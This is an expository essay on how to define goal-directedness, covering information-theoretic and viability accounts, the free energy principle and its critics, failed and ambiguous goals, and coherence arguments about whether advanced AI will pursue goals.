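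2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival. If scrambling leaves the agent heading for a random location, it misses the food 24% of the time. This is because the food is at one of the ends two times in five, and three of the five headings then leave it out of reach.

Information can also do harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Scrambling this information would help the bacterium survive, so the information has negative value. Their measure can therefore identify a kind of mistake, which is hard to do if a system's goal is defined as whatever state it reaches.

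How well a system persists depends on the measure of persistence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, because only a tiny proportion of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. They acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well while turning into something else. A frozen corpse would score better than the living body. They could instead use the probability that the system stays within a set of viable states, but then they would have to specify the set, which they call "incredibly challenging" even for *E. coli*.

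The scientist still has to choose the system's boundaries and the time period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit this but argue that the choice is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function, because their measure applies to any physical system and almost every goal that takes time requires the agent to keep existing. They also suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the boundaries and time periods that give the highest scores, but leave this to future work.

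### Goals as a bias towards viability

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) combine closure with the older idea of compensating for disturbances. They define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", in which a system produces the constraints it depends on and compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it viable, meaning able to carry on. They think returning to an attractor is too weak a condition, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. Their definition excludes a system that merely relaxes to equilibrium, such as the marble, and one whose goal comes from outside, such as the thermostat.

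Persistence is "biased" when a system's response to a disturbance depends on whether the disturbance threatens its survival. A cell that loses water works to regain it, but it may do nothing about a current that carries it a millimetre to the left. Both disturbances change the cell's state, but only the water loss threatens its life. A marble's response depends on how far and in which direction someone pushes it, regardless of whether the push threatens its survival.

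López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a test for closure. The investigator maps which parts produce or repair which others, disables one part, and watches whether the system restores or replaces it. A cell usually makes more enzymes after some are destroyed, whereas a thermostat does not replace a sensor that has been removed. The investigator also has to record anything that the experimenter or a host organism supplies, to avoid attributing to a virus what its host builds.

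The investigator must first specify the system's boundary, the time period and the variables that count towards viability. The result is a profile of evidence relative to those choices, which need not give a yes or no answer. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as a first step, not a complete experimental programme.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston assumes much less in his free energy principle, which he set out at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). The principle requires a system to have a boundary and a stationary distribution, but it does not require the system's parts to produce one another.

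Suppose a system's state changes partly by a fixed rule and partly through random noise. The probabilities of its states may eventually stop changing, even though the system keeps moving between them. Those settled probabilities are the stationary distribution, p(x).

Friston calls the boundary a Markov blanket and defines it by dividing the variables into four groups. External variables describe the surroundings, and internal variables describe the inside of the system. The boundary consists of sensory variables, which the outside affects directly, and active variables, which the inside affects directly. For a cell, it would include the membrane and its receptors.

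The surprise of a state is then −ln p(x), measured in nats. A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9 nats. Surprise in this sense measures only how unusual the state is for that system, and doesn't require anyone to feel surprised.

Under certain assumptions about the noise, the rule that governs the system's motion takes the form

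average rate of change = (Γ + R) × the slope of ln p(x),

where Γ measures the strength of the noise. The Γ part moves the system towards more likely states, and the R part makes it circulate among states that are equally likely. On average, then, the system looks as if it were avoiding surprise. If a fish is nearly always in water, being in water is unsurprising for the fish, and followers of the principle read this likely state as one that the fish prefers.

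Friston also says that the internal variables behave as if they encoded beliefs about the outside. Free energy is the surprise of the system's internal, sensory and active variables plus a second term, which measures how far those beliefs are from the correct ones. The second term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

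### A jiggled marble

One of the simplest systems with a stationary distribution obeys the equation

dx = −θ(x − μ)dt + σ dW.

In a short time dt, the state x moves towards the mean μ by a fraction θ dt of its distance from μ, and the noise term σ dW adds a random change with variance σ² dt. The noise increases the variance of x at a rate of σ², while the movement towards the mean reduces it at a rate of 2θ times the current variance. These rates are equal when the variance is σ²/(2θ).

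If θ is 1 and σ² is 2, the variance is 1. The stationary distribution is a bell curve around μ, and the surprise is

−ln p(x) = (x − μ)²/2 + ½ ln 2π.

The surprise is 0.92 nats at the mean and 5.42 nats at a state 3 units away. The difference is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats, so the system is about 90 times less likely to be near that state than near the mean. The slope of the surprise is x − μ and the average motion is −(x − μ), so on average the system moves directly toward lower surprise.

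The heated room obeys this equation if gusts of wind add and remove heat at random. With K at 9, k at 1 and the outside at 0 °C, the most likely temperature is 18 °C. If it takes 10 units of heat to warm the room by one degree, θ is 1. If the gusts make σ² equal to 2, the reference value of 20 °C is 2 nats more surprising than 18 °C. The preferred state is therefore the held value, 18 °C. But with the heater off, the temperature varies around 0 °C and that becomes the preferred state, so the room has a preferred state even when nothing is controlling it.

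A marble in a randomly jiggled bowl of thick syrup fits the same description. Near the bottom, the slope pulls the marble back in proportion to its distance, and the syrup stops it from coasting, so its position along any one direction obeys the equation. A position three standard deviations from the bottom is 4.5 nats more surprising than the bottom itself. If likely states count as preferred ones, the marble prefers the bottom. Requiring a boundary does not seem to exclude the marble, since its surface separates the glass inside from the syrup.

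Even for the marble, the preferred state depends on which quantity is recorded. The marble moves in two dimensions across the bowl. Its most likely position is the bottom, but its most likely *distance* from the bottom is one unit, because there are many more places one unit away than at the centre. In terms of distance, the bottom is infinitely surprising. Recording distance instead of position therefore changes the marble's preferred state from the bottom to a ring around it, even though its motion is the same.

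The period of time matters just as much for living things. Over a thousand years, the most likely state of any mammal is dead. A supporter of the principle therefore has to consider only the period when the animal is alive, but then it is unsurprising that its likely states are ones in which it is alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson object more generally that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all be described this way. They think the task is to find out which of these systems regenerate their own organisation.

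### Disputes about the mathematics

Other critics doubt that the argument's conclusion follows even from its own assumptions. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined each step of an early version that Friston published in 2013 and compared it with later versions.

Biehl and colleagues found that these papers define the boundary in two different ways. One definition requires that internal and external variables never act on each other directly. The other requires that once the sensory and active variables are known, the internal variables give no further information about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. In one counterexample, with a single variable of each kind, the internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, but they still have a correlation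 of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are held fixed.

The claim about beliefs has a more serious problem. Friston had argued that the mismatch between the system's beliefs and the correct ones has a slope of zero, so it must be at its minimum, and the beliefs must be correct. But the slope has to be zero at every state of the system, so changes in the internal and active variables never alter the mismatch. A mismatch fixed at 5 nats meets this condition just as well as one fixed at zero. Biehl and colleagues construct systems in which the mismatch is as large as one likes, and others in which no suitable beliefs exist at all.

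Later versions of the principle attach the beliefs to the most likely internal state given the state of the boundary, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues say that this is a different proposal and that their counterexamples do not apply to it. They add that the boundary alone then determines the beliefs, so it is unclear in what sense the inside of the system encodes them.

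In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied linear systems, which include the jiggled marble. They argued that the principle, as usually written, is uninformative about the behavior of many physical systems. They also found that its supporters were ambiguous about what they meant by the flow of the most likely state.

A small example shows why such an ambiguity matters. Suppose a boundary variable s drifts back towards zero at a rate of s, with random kicks, and an internal variable y moves towards s at a rate of s − y. Because y lags behind, its most likely value for a given s is half of s. When s is 2 and y is 1, y is rising at a rate of 1. But s is falling at an average rate of 2, so the most likely value of y is falling at a rate of 1. An argument that treats the rate of change of y as the rate of change of its most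 likely value therefore gets even the direction wrong.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that there was an ambiguity but reply that the critics misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. In a separate comment, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) finds the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel concedes that the usual version, which assigns probabilities to states, is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version about whole paths through the state space would restore the principle's power to explain.

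Resolving this dispute will not settle whether the principle can define goals. The critics mainly attack the step from surprise to beliefs, but treating likely states as preferred ones requires only a stationary distribution, which the marble has. If a version about paths does apply to more systems, it will probably also count more things like the marble as having goals.

### Goals that conflict with survival

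A homing missile that works properly destroys itself. Mossio and Bich can say that the missile's goal is extrinsic, and López-Díaz and Gershenson can reply that an externally assigned goal is not goal-directedness in their sense. The missile doesn't refute either account, but neither account explains what the missile and the falcon have in common, even though both turn when their target turns.

The free energy principle has no separate category for artefacts, so it must apply to the missile directly. A missile in flight has no stationary distribution, because it never settles into a pattern. If we wait until its state stops changing, it will most likely be wreckage. A missile that misses the ship and sinks also ends up as wreckage, so the distribution does not distinguish a hit from a miss.

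Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upstream, spawn and die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives a salmon's information about its home stream a negative value if the salmon would live longer without it. It is strange to class this salmon with the mutant bacterium that swims away from food, because the bacterium is defective and the salmon is doing what healthy salmon do.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert remark that almost every goal requires continued existence, which explains part of the salmon's behaviour. A salmon has reason to avoid bears because it cannot spawn if one catches it halfway up the river. But something that nearly every goal requires need not itself be the goal, just as most journeys require fuel but few people travel in order to have fuel. We can tell a goal from a requirement by what the system does when the two conflict, and the salmon spawns even when it cannot also survive.

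A person who dies for a cause can maintain both their body and something that endangers it. During a hunger strike, the striker's body compensates for the lack of food by breaking down fat and muscle to keep its blood sugar up, while the striker counters attempts to end the fast by refusing every offer of food. Mossio and Bich's account fits the body's response very well, but it does not explain how a system whose basic goal is its own existence comes to have a goal that overrides that one.

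### Lineages and larger wholes

Defenders of the proposal can answer that something larger persists when the individual dies. This answer works well for some cells. As a human embryo's hand develops, the cells between the fingers die, separating the fingers. The body that produced these cells maintains itself partly through their death.

For the salmon, the larger system would be its lineage, the chain of parents and offspring. According to Mossio and Bich, theories that trace goals to a history of natural selection already treat the lineage as the system whose existence depends on the effects of its traits, though they admit that it is unusual to say that lineages have goals. Spawning continues the lineage, and the lineage produced the salmon, so there is a loop of the right general kind. Mossio and Bich prefer to start from the individual, because a lineage can continue only if its members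 keep themselves alive long enough to reproduce. But they have no objection in principle to closure in larger systems, such as symbioses and ecosystems.

Explaining spawning by the persistence of the lineage may identify what the spawning maintains without showing that the salmon itself has a goal. It also requires choosing among several lineages, such as the salmon's own descendants or the whole species. A salmon that digs its nest where another has already laid eggs may help its own descendants while doing nothing for the species.

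Closure at least limits which larger systems someone can choose. A moth that flies into a candle adds a little fuel to the flame. If any system that lasted longer as a result could be chosen, the moth's death would count as serving the flame's persistence. But flames do not produce or maintain moths, so the two do not form a closed whole.

The same limit makes it hard to account for everyone who dies for a cause. A country may have fed, taught and protected the soldier who dies for it, so the country is a plausible larger whole. But someone who drowns trying to save a stranger's dog belongs to no whole that the dog's survival would maintain. A defender could propose humanity as the larger whole, but humanity would have persisted just as well without the rescue attempt.

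## Goals never reached, and which of several goals a system has

Someone who drowns before reaching a dog they were trying to save still had the goal of saving it. Such failures are a problem for the maintained-state definition, because a system that fails does not keep, return to or converge on its goal. Tugby considers this a more fundamental problem than the definition's implication that a marble in a bowl has a goal. People may accept that a marble has a weak sort of goal, but it is much harder to accept that a cat has no goal whenever the mouse stays away.

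### Systems that fail

In 1963 Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole while nothing comes out. The cat catches nothing, so there is no outcome to name as its goal. Braithwaite's account can handle this case, because other cats have crouched in the same way and caught mice. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like this "trial and success" theories. In these theories, an observer sees several systems of the same kind reach an outcome by different routes, and then attributes that outcome to all of them as their goal.

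The successes of similar systems can't identify a system's goal if systems of that kind always fail. Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey without killing it. Tugby adds scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. No route leads to the discovery, so the search cannot be plastic, and a nonexistent element cannot send back the signals that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) required for feedback.

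The 1943 paper also mentions machines that keep overshooting. Suppose a unit that can heat or cool reads a room's temperature once an hour, then moves it toward 20 °C by two and a half times the gap. A room that starts at 18 °C goes to 23 °C, then 15.5 °C, then 26.75 °C. Each swing is larger than the last, so 20 °C is not an attractor.

An observer can still pick out 20 °C from the unit's behaviour, because every correction heads towards it and the corrections get smaller as the room gets closer to it. A marble balanced on top of a dome, by contrast, moves away from the top when nudged. A definition could therefore allow for overshooting by considering the direction of a system's corrections rather than where the system ends up. This doesn't help with the cat, because it is sitting still.

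### Mouse, bird or cream

Scheffler considered dropping the requirement that a system reach its goal, but this led to a second difficulty, because it then becomes hard to tell which goal the system has. A cat crouching at a hole might be waiting for a mouse, but its crouch fits the goals of catching a bird or drinking a bowl of cream just as well. If nothing comes out of the hole, the cat has failed to get any of them.

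Tugby points out that this is more than a gap in the observer's knowledge. If behaviour is all there is to having a goal, and the cat's behaviour fits three goals equally well, then no fact makes one of them the cat's goal. Someone who thinks the goal lies in the cat's mind can still say that the goal is a mouse, even if nobody can tell.

### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. No mouse appeared, but if one had, the cat would have caught it. This kind of statement, called a counterfactual, doesn't mention goals. Nagel himself used one when he described the kidneys by what they would have done if the blood had contained more water.

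Tugby tests this repair by comparing it with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, in the same way. In the simplest version, the cat's crouch is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that appeared, adjusting to its movements. But suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon, so it would ignore the mouse. It is then false that the cat would catch a mouse that appeared, even though the cat was waiting for one.

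Nissen had described a similar case in 1981, in which someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if they saw an intimidating lock. The philosopher C. B. Martin later imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

Adding "provided that the cat's goal stays the same" would make the definition circular. David Lewis found a better proviso for dispositions. He considered only cases in which the wire keeps, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. The counterfactual for the cat then becomes "if a mouse appeared, and the cat kept certain physical and psychological properties until the hunt was over, the cat would catch the mouse". This deals with the salmon because the salmon interferes by changing the cat.

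It may matter a great deal which properties the cat has to keep, though Tugby does not think it matters much. The salmon changes the cat's interest in the mouse. If the proviso requires the cat to keep that interest, the definition is circular again. If it requires the cat to keep a certain brain state instead, someone has to find out which state that is, and the definition no longer depends on behaviour alone.

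Tugby himself objects that the proviso doesn't help when the interference leaves the system unchanged. A large enough pile of uranium has the disposition to start a chain reaction, even if boron rods prevent one by absorbing the radiation. Similarly, the prey of Ehring's bird might cast strange shadows that disorient it whenever it attacks. The bird would never kill anything, although killing would still be its goal and its abilities would be unchanged.

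A counterfactual can also be true when the disposition is absent. Lewis imagined a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys someone nearby so much that they tear it apart, so the dish would break if struck. Similarly, Ehring's bird would pursue and wound any prey that appeared, so the analysis makes wounding its goal. Scheffler's cat would likewise go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.

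A reasonable reply about the cream is that crouching beside a hole makes a cat more likely to catch a mouse but no more likely to get cream. But this reply does not work for Ehring's bird, because if the bird never kills, its attacks make wounding more likely and killing no more likely.

Andrew Woodfield suggested adding that the outcome would occur if there were no obstacles. This is trivial if "obstacle" means anything that prevents the outcome, so the definition would have to list the obstacles. For the cat, the list would include salmon, a barking dog, a pane of glass over the hole and indefinitely many other things, so nobody could finish it.

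Restricting the counterfactual to ideal conditions does not avoid the dilemma. Tugby discusses a dog that paws at the door of a cave because it wants to get out. If the door opened and let in freezing air, the dog might decide to stay. If we said that these conditions were not ideal, we would be relying on our belief that the dog's goal was to leave.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman require only that the outcome follow in a "suitable proportion" of cases, which Tugby calls one of the more promising recent proposals about dispositions. The salmon would then prevent the outcome in only a few of the many possible cases in which a mouse appears. But the suitable proportion cannot be the same for every system. A thermostat that failed half the time would be broken, whereas only one in tens of millions of human sperm fertilises an egg. Anyone choosing the proportion for each system would probably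 rely on already knowing its goal.

Tugby does not claim to have ruled out every counterfactual definition. He also asks what makes the counterfactuals true. If the dog would leave the cave *because* leaving is its goal, the goal explains the counterfactual and so cannot consist in it. This objection is more worrying for dogs than for thermostats, because an engineer can explain why a thermostat would turn on the heater in a colder room by describing its sensor and switch, without mentioning a goal.

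### A representation of the goal

Philosophers such as Fred Adams and R. J. Faber held that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. This representation fixes what the goal is, so the goal itself need not exist. Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial could be such a representation.

This accounts well for goals that a system fails to reach. A cat with a mouse in mind is waiting for a mouse, whatever comes out of the hole. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C but its sensor slips and the room stays at 30 °C, the thermostat is failing to reach its goal of 20 °C.

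The dial does not settle the thermostat's goal by itself, because we still have to explain why its position represents 20 °C. The number printed beside it does not explain this, since a thermostat with a blank dial would work just as well. If the position represents 20 °C because it makes the heater correct departures from 20 °C, then it represents 30 °C once the sensor has slipped and the heater corrects departures from 30 °C instead. The thermostat would then not be failing. To call it a failure, we have to appeal to how the thermostat used to behave or what its makers intended.

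Tugby doubts that thermostats are complex enough to represent anything, and that anyone can explain representation without using the idea of a goal. According to Okasha, Nagel made the related objection that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to become a frog.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more convincing case, the zebra finch. Young males learn their song from their fathers and practise it thousands of times. In recordings, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt is closer to the father's song. The finch's brain therefore seems to compare each attempt with a standard that the finch hasn't yet met. Researchers could in principle identify that standard even if the finch never met it. But a thermostat or a bacterium contains no standard so clearly separate from its ordinary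 behaviour.

### What past success selected

Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan explained a trait's function by its history. Roughly, the function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Wright did not equate functions with goals, as his example of the plankton shows, but someone could explain goals in a similar way. The cat's crouch would be directed at catching mice because cats crouch at mouseholes as a result of having caught mice there. The cat's ancestors may have caught the mice, with natural selection preserving the behavior, or the cat itself may have caught them and learned to crouch there again.

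This account excludes cream as the cat's goal, because crouching at holes has never brought cats cream. It also gives Ehring's bird the right goal if its ancestors lived by killing prey. The past successes can be very rare, as they are for sperm.

This theory still requires some past success, so it is a "trial and success" theory with the trials moved into the past. Nobody has ever found an element that doesn't exist, so no past success can make finding one a scientist's goal. A defender could say that selection favoured a general ability to make and follow plans, and that the scientist's plan determines the goal. But a plan is a representation, so the defender must explain what makes it a plan for one thing and not another.

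Thermostats have a history of selection even though they don't reproduce, because manufacturers copy designs that work and drop those that don't. This history could explain why a thermostat's goal is to hold whatever temperature the dial sets, and why a slipped sensor is a fault. But manufacturers copy designs because they want to sell thermostats that control temperature, so this account, like one based on a designer's intention, explains the thermostat's goal by someone else's goal.

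### Directedness without a further explanation

Tugby draws a different lesson from the failed definitions of dispositions. Some philosophers now think that a disposition is a basic property, called a power, which is directed at an outcome whether or not that outcome occurs. A cup can be fragile even if nobody drops it. Tugby suggests that having a goal is having a power of this kind that a system exercises in a plastic and persistent way. Behaviour and counterfactuals are then evidence of the goal, but having the goal does not consist in them.

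On this view, failure to reach a goal is unsurprising, because many powers never produce their outcomes. A thermostat has a goal even if nobody ever switches it on. Ehring's bird has the power to kill as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology, even if something prevents it from killing.

But the bird also has the power to wound, which it exercises on every hunt. The cat has powers to catch mice, catch birds and drink cream, so Scheffler's second difficulty arises again, this time about which power matters. Tugby considers a similar question about a doctor who is physically able both to heal and to murder. Because she is benevolent, healing is her immediate power, and she would need a radical psychological change to gain an immediate power to murder. This answer relies on what the doctor wants, so it would also work for the cat, but not for a thermostat with a slipped sensor. The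 thermostat has the power to hold the room at 30 °C, and perhaps also a power to hold it at 20 °C that the sensor blocks. Tugby's theory does not determine which of these is its goal.

Tugby also says it is not entirely clear whether his account can cover impossible goals. People have tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, but nobody can have the power to do it. Anyone who wants to know a system's goal must still use the same behavioural evidence as before, because the theory provides no other way to detect a power.

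### A cat assembled by chance

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form an exact copy of a living cat. The copy has no ancestors and has never caught anything, but it walks to the nearest mousehole and crouches. Donald Davidson made a similar thought experiment famous, using a copy of himself.

On the maintained-state definition, the copy has the same goals as the original because it behaves the same way. Tugby's account of powers gives the same result, since powers depend only on what a system is like now. If goals depend on representations, the answer depends on whether the copy's brain states can represent mice before it has met one.

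If goals depend on past success, the copy's first crouch has no goal. Millikan accepted the same conclusion about functions. Once the copy had learned from catching a few mice, its crouching would be directed at mice, even if it looked exactly the same.

That seems wrong for a cat, but history is harder to ignore in simpler systems. Suppose a thermostat forms by accident and holds a room at 30 °C. Its parts are arranged like those of a manufactured thermostat whose sensor has slipped. We have good reason to call the manufactured thermostat faulty, but no reason to say the accidental one should be holding 20 °C. If the copied cat always pounced slightly to the left of the mouse, most people would probably say it kept missing. They may be assuming that it has a mind like the original cat's, and that this mind determines its goal regardless of its history.

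### Water, health or survival?

Even a system that succeeds can have several candidate goals. Nagel took the kidneys' goal to be a steady water content in the blood, but the right amount of water keeps an animal healthy, and health keeps it alive, so health or survival could also be the goal. Tugby describes organisms as hierarchies in which the goals of cells and organs contribute to the goals of larger systems, with survival and perhaps reproduction at the top.

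Natural selection does not determine which effect in a chain of effects is the goal. Okasha considers a behaviour that leads to one effect, which leads to a second effect that helps the animal reproduce. Because the first effect brings about the second, it also helps the animal reproduce. He concludes that picking out one effect as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and thinks the same is probably true of "the" goal.

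We could say that the kidneys' goals are to keep the body's water content steady, keep the person healthy and keep the person alive. This causes no problem as long as each goal leads to the next, but sometimes they conflict. When a heart is too weak to pump properly, the kidneys often retain salt and water as if the body had lost fluid. They do this in response to signs of poor blood flow, and they continue even when the extra fluid collects in the lungs and makes the patient worse. Judged only by what they do, their goal is much closer to correcting those signs than to keeping the patient alive.

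### Blood clotting and markers

Blood clotting also depends on a sign of the problem. Hill and colleagues explain that clotting begins when platelets, small cell fragments in the blood, become active. A cut in a blood vessel exposes collagen, a large protein, to the blood. Platelets have no receptor for injury itself, but they have one that responds to short repeats of three amino acids (glycine, proline and hydroxyproline) in the collagen, and this contact sets off clotting.

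Hill and colleagues call the amino-acid sequence a *marker*, meaning a physical sign of an object or event that may require action. They suggest that responding to the sequence is faster than responding to the injury, because injuries vary greatly while the sequence stays the same. But the sequence can also be present on a fatty plaque in an artery. The platelets may then form a clot that blocks the artery, even though there is no injury there.

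Markers can mislead animals and plants can exploit them, as Hill and colleagues show with other examples.

| Behaviour | Marker | What the marker usually indicates | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toad approaches prey | A long shape moving lengthwise | A worm | A dummy in a laboratory |
| A *C. elegans* worm approaches bacteria | An odour | Food | Some bacteria that infect the worm |
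| A bird feeds a chick | The chick's song | Its own young | The young of a parasitic species |
| A fly approaches a smell | An odour of food | Food | A Venus flytrap |

If we judge by the platelets' behaviour alone, clotting seems to have the goal of covering exposed collagen, so a clot that blocks an artery counts as a success. Hill and colleagues say that the goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss, and that clotting on a plaque is therefore a mistake.

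Hill and colleagues treat autoimmune disease in the same way. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had objected in 1984 that the immune system attacks the body's own cells in these diseases, so Nagel's account would make destroying those cells a goal of the immune system. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The immune system attacks the wrong target because it cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection.

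These are sensible claims for a biologist to make, but the idea of a marker does not justify them. Hill and colleagues' formal definition of a marker mentions the organism's goal, so someone has to know the goal before they can identify the marker. They start from the premise that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and avoiding predators, and judge an action correct or mistaken by whether it serves those goals. Someone who wants to define goals without a standard of correctness needs a different reason to say that the goal is preventing blood loss rather than covering collagen.

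Learning sometimes provides evidence of which goal a system has. Some *C. elegans* worms at first approach the odour of harmful bacteria, but avoid it after experience with them. Reaching the odour cannot have been their only goal, because they changed their response when following it led to harm. Ashby's homeostat similarly changes its own connections when a variable leaves its limits. In both cases, someone who watches for long enough can find a goal that the first one served, without examining the system's internal workings. This does not show that the worm's goal is survival, because the worm presumably detects the harm through another signal in its body, which could also mislead it.

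Platelets do not learn to distinguish a plaque from a wound. Over many generations, however, natural selection could change the sequence they respond to. Hill and colleagues note that a variant marker would have an advantage if it made clotting faster and so protected better against blood loss. If a system shows its goal by changing its response when a marker fails, the goal of preventing blood loss belongs to the lineage and not to the platelets of any one animal.

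## Why any behaviour can be given a goal

Preventing blood loss and covering exposed collagen are both reasonable candidates for the goal of clotting. But if anything can be a candidate, the definition would be trivial, not just too liberal. Even a kicked rock would have a goal, because someone can always describe a set of states that it keeps or reaches.

### States that every system keeps

A puck sliding in a straight line across frictionless ice never leaves the set of states it will pass through from now on, because that set by definition includes every state the puck reaches. The same is true of a gas, a galaxy or a drunk person walking home, even if nobody can yet list the states. If staying in a set of states is enough for having a goal, all of these systems have one. Requiring the set to be small doesn't exclude them, since a single path takes up almost none of the state space.

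A goal can also be assigned without knowing the system's future. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, so its total energy never changes. A sealed and perfectly insulated box that contains 500 joules today will contain 500 joules tomorrow, whether it holds a gas or a clock running down. Every isolated system therefore maintains at least one familiar physical quantity.

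Requiring the system to return after a disturbance rules out both constructions. A sideways push sends the puck off its line, and the puck never comes back. If someone opens the box, adds 10 joules and closes it again, the box stays at 510 joules instead of returning to 500.

But an observer can choose the target set after the push, just as they can pick the spot where a kicked rock stops. The puck's new path then counts as a target set that it reached despite the push. A second push would take the puck off this path too, so the definition has to cover possible disturbances as well as actual ones.

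Requiring the target set to be small and named in advance is not quite enough to rule out trivial goals. Suppose a rock slides 20 cm for each joule of energy in a kick, and a small sensor on the rock stores the energy of the latest kick and the distance moved since. Let the target set be every state in which the rock lies still and the stored distance is 20 cm for each stored joule. This set is small because it allows only one distance for each energy. Each kick takes the rock out of the set, and the rock returns to the set when it stops. An observer can therefore name the set before anyone kicks the rock and correctly predict that the rock will return to it after every kick, which in effect gives the rock the goal of lying wherever the latest kick sends it.

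The trick works because the state includes a record of the disturbance. An observer could leave the sensor out of the description, but Flint says to include everything involved.

### Rewarding whatever the system does

Utility functions allow a similar construction. Suppose a system acts twice, going left or right each time. Its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, is to go left first and then do the opposite of its first action, which produces the history "left, right". Two utility functions make this policy optimal.

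| History | Function A: 1 for the history the policy produces | Function B: 1 for each action that follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 1 |
| Left, right | 1 | 2 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 |

Under function A, the system scores 1 only by going left and then right, so the policy is optimal. If something forces the system to go right first, both second actions score 0, so neither is better under function A. Under function B, going left after a forced move to the right scores 1, while going right again scores 0.

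The recipe does not depend on the policy. It works for all eight policies the example allows, which come from two options for the first action and two in each of the two situations that can follow it. Function B also makes the policy optimal after a disturbance, which the set of states on the puck's path could not do.

The construction can't be used to predict behaviour, because nobody can write down either function without already knowing the policy. An observer who has seen only the first move, to the left, could write a function that favours "left, left" or one that favours "left, right", so neither helps to predict the second move.

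### A robot that only twitches

This construction became important in a dispute about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. Decision theorists have shown that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, transitivity, is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Agents that violate such conditions can lose money for nothing, for example by paying to swap C for B, B for A and A for C. Yudkowsky argued that a strongly optimised agent will therefore appear coherent to humans, who will not be able to predict any violation.

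*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, to some people's conclusion that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. Goal-directed here means consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever twitch it makes after each possible history and 0 to anything else. Hardly anyone would call this robot goal-directed in the ordinary sense, so maximising expected utility doesn't imply being goal-directed. As Grace reconstructs the argument, coherence alone also cannot show AI to be dangerous, because any behaviour can be coherent and not all behaviour is dangerous.

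In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object maximises some utility function of this kind. He argues that an object will still seem goal-directed to an observer who has good reason to model it that way, so goal-directedness depends on whether the goal is a useful explanation.

Grace replies that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out, so it may still be evidence about what an AI will do. She adds that an agent may look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. She imagines an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one.

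The assistant might want exactly that sequence of purchases. But it might instead have separate preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weigh them differently each time. It would then have a reason to change, and if it could notice and correct the inconsistency, it would later behave differently. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

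Grace's replies rely on preferences inside the agent, so they help the prediction about AI more than they help anyone defining goals by behaviour. Such a person could answer that the couples would behave differently in other circumstances, such as if a landslide closed the mountain road. This would distinguish the couples, but function B already scores every action in every circumstance, so it would fit either couple.

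Grace also acknowledges that the arguments may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have stayed inconsistent in some well-known choices between gambles.

### Three explanations of the same choices

The same difficulty arises for people, not just in contrived examples like twitching robots and kicked rocks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. In their model, a reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner*, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy.

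Suppose an observer already knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more watching cannot help. The observer's task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose the policy is to drink coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for coffee in the morning and for tea in the afternoon | Reward for the other drink | Resulting policy |
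|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee, then tea |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee, then tea |
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Coffee, then tea |

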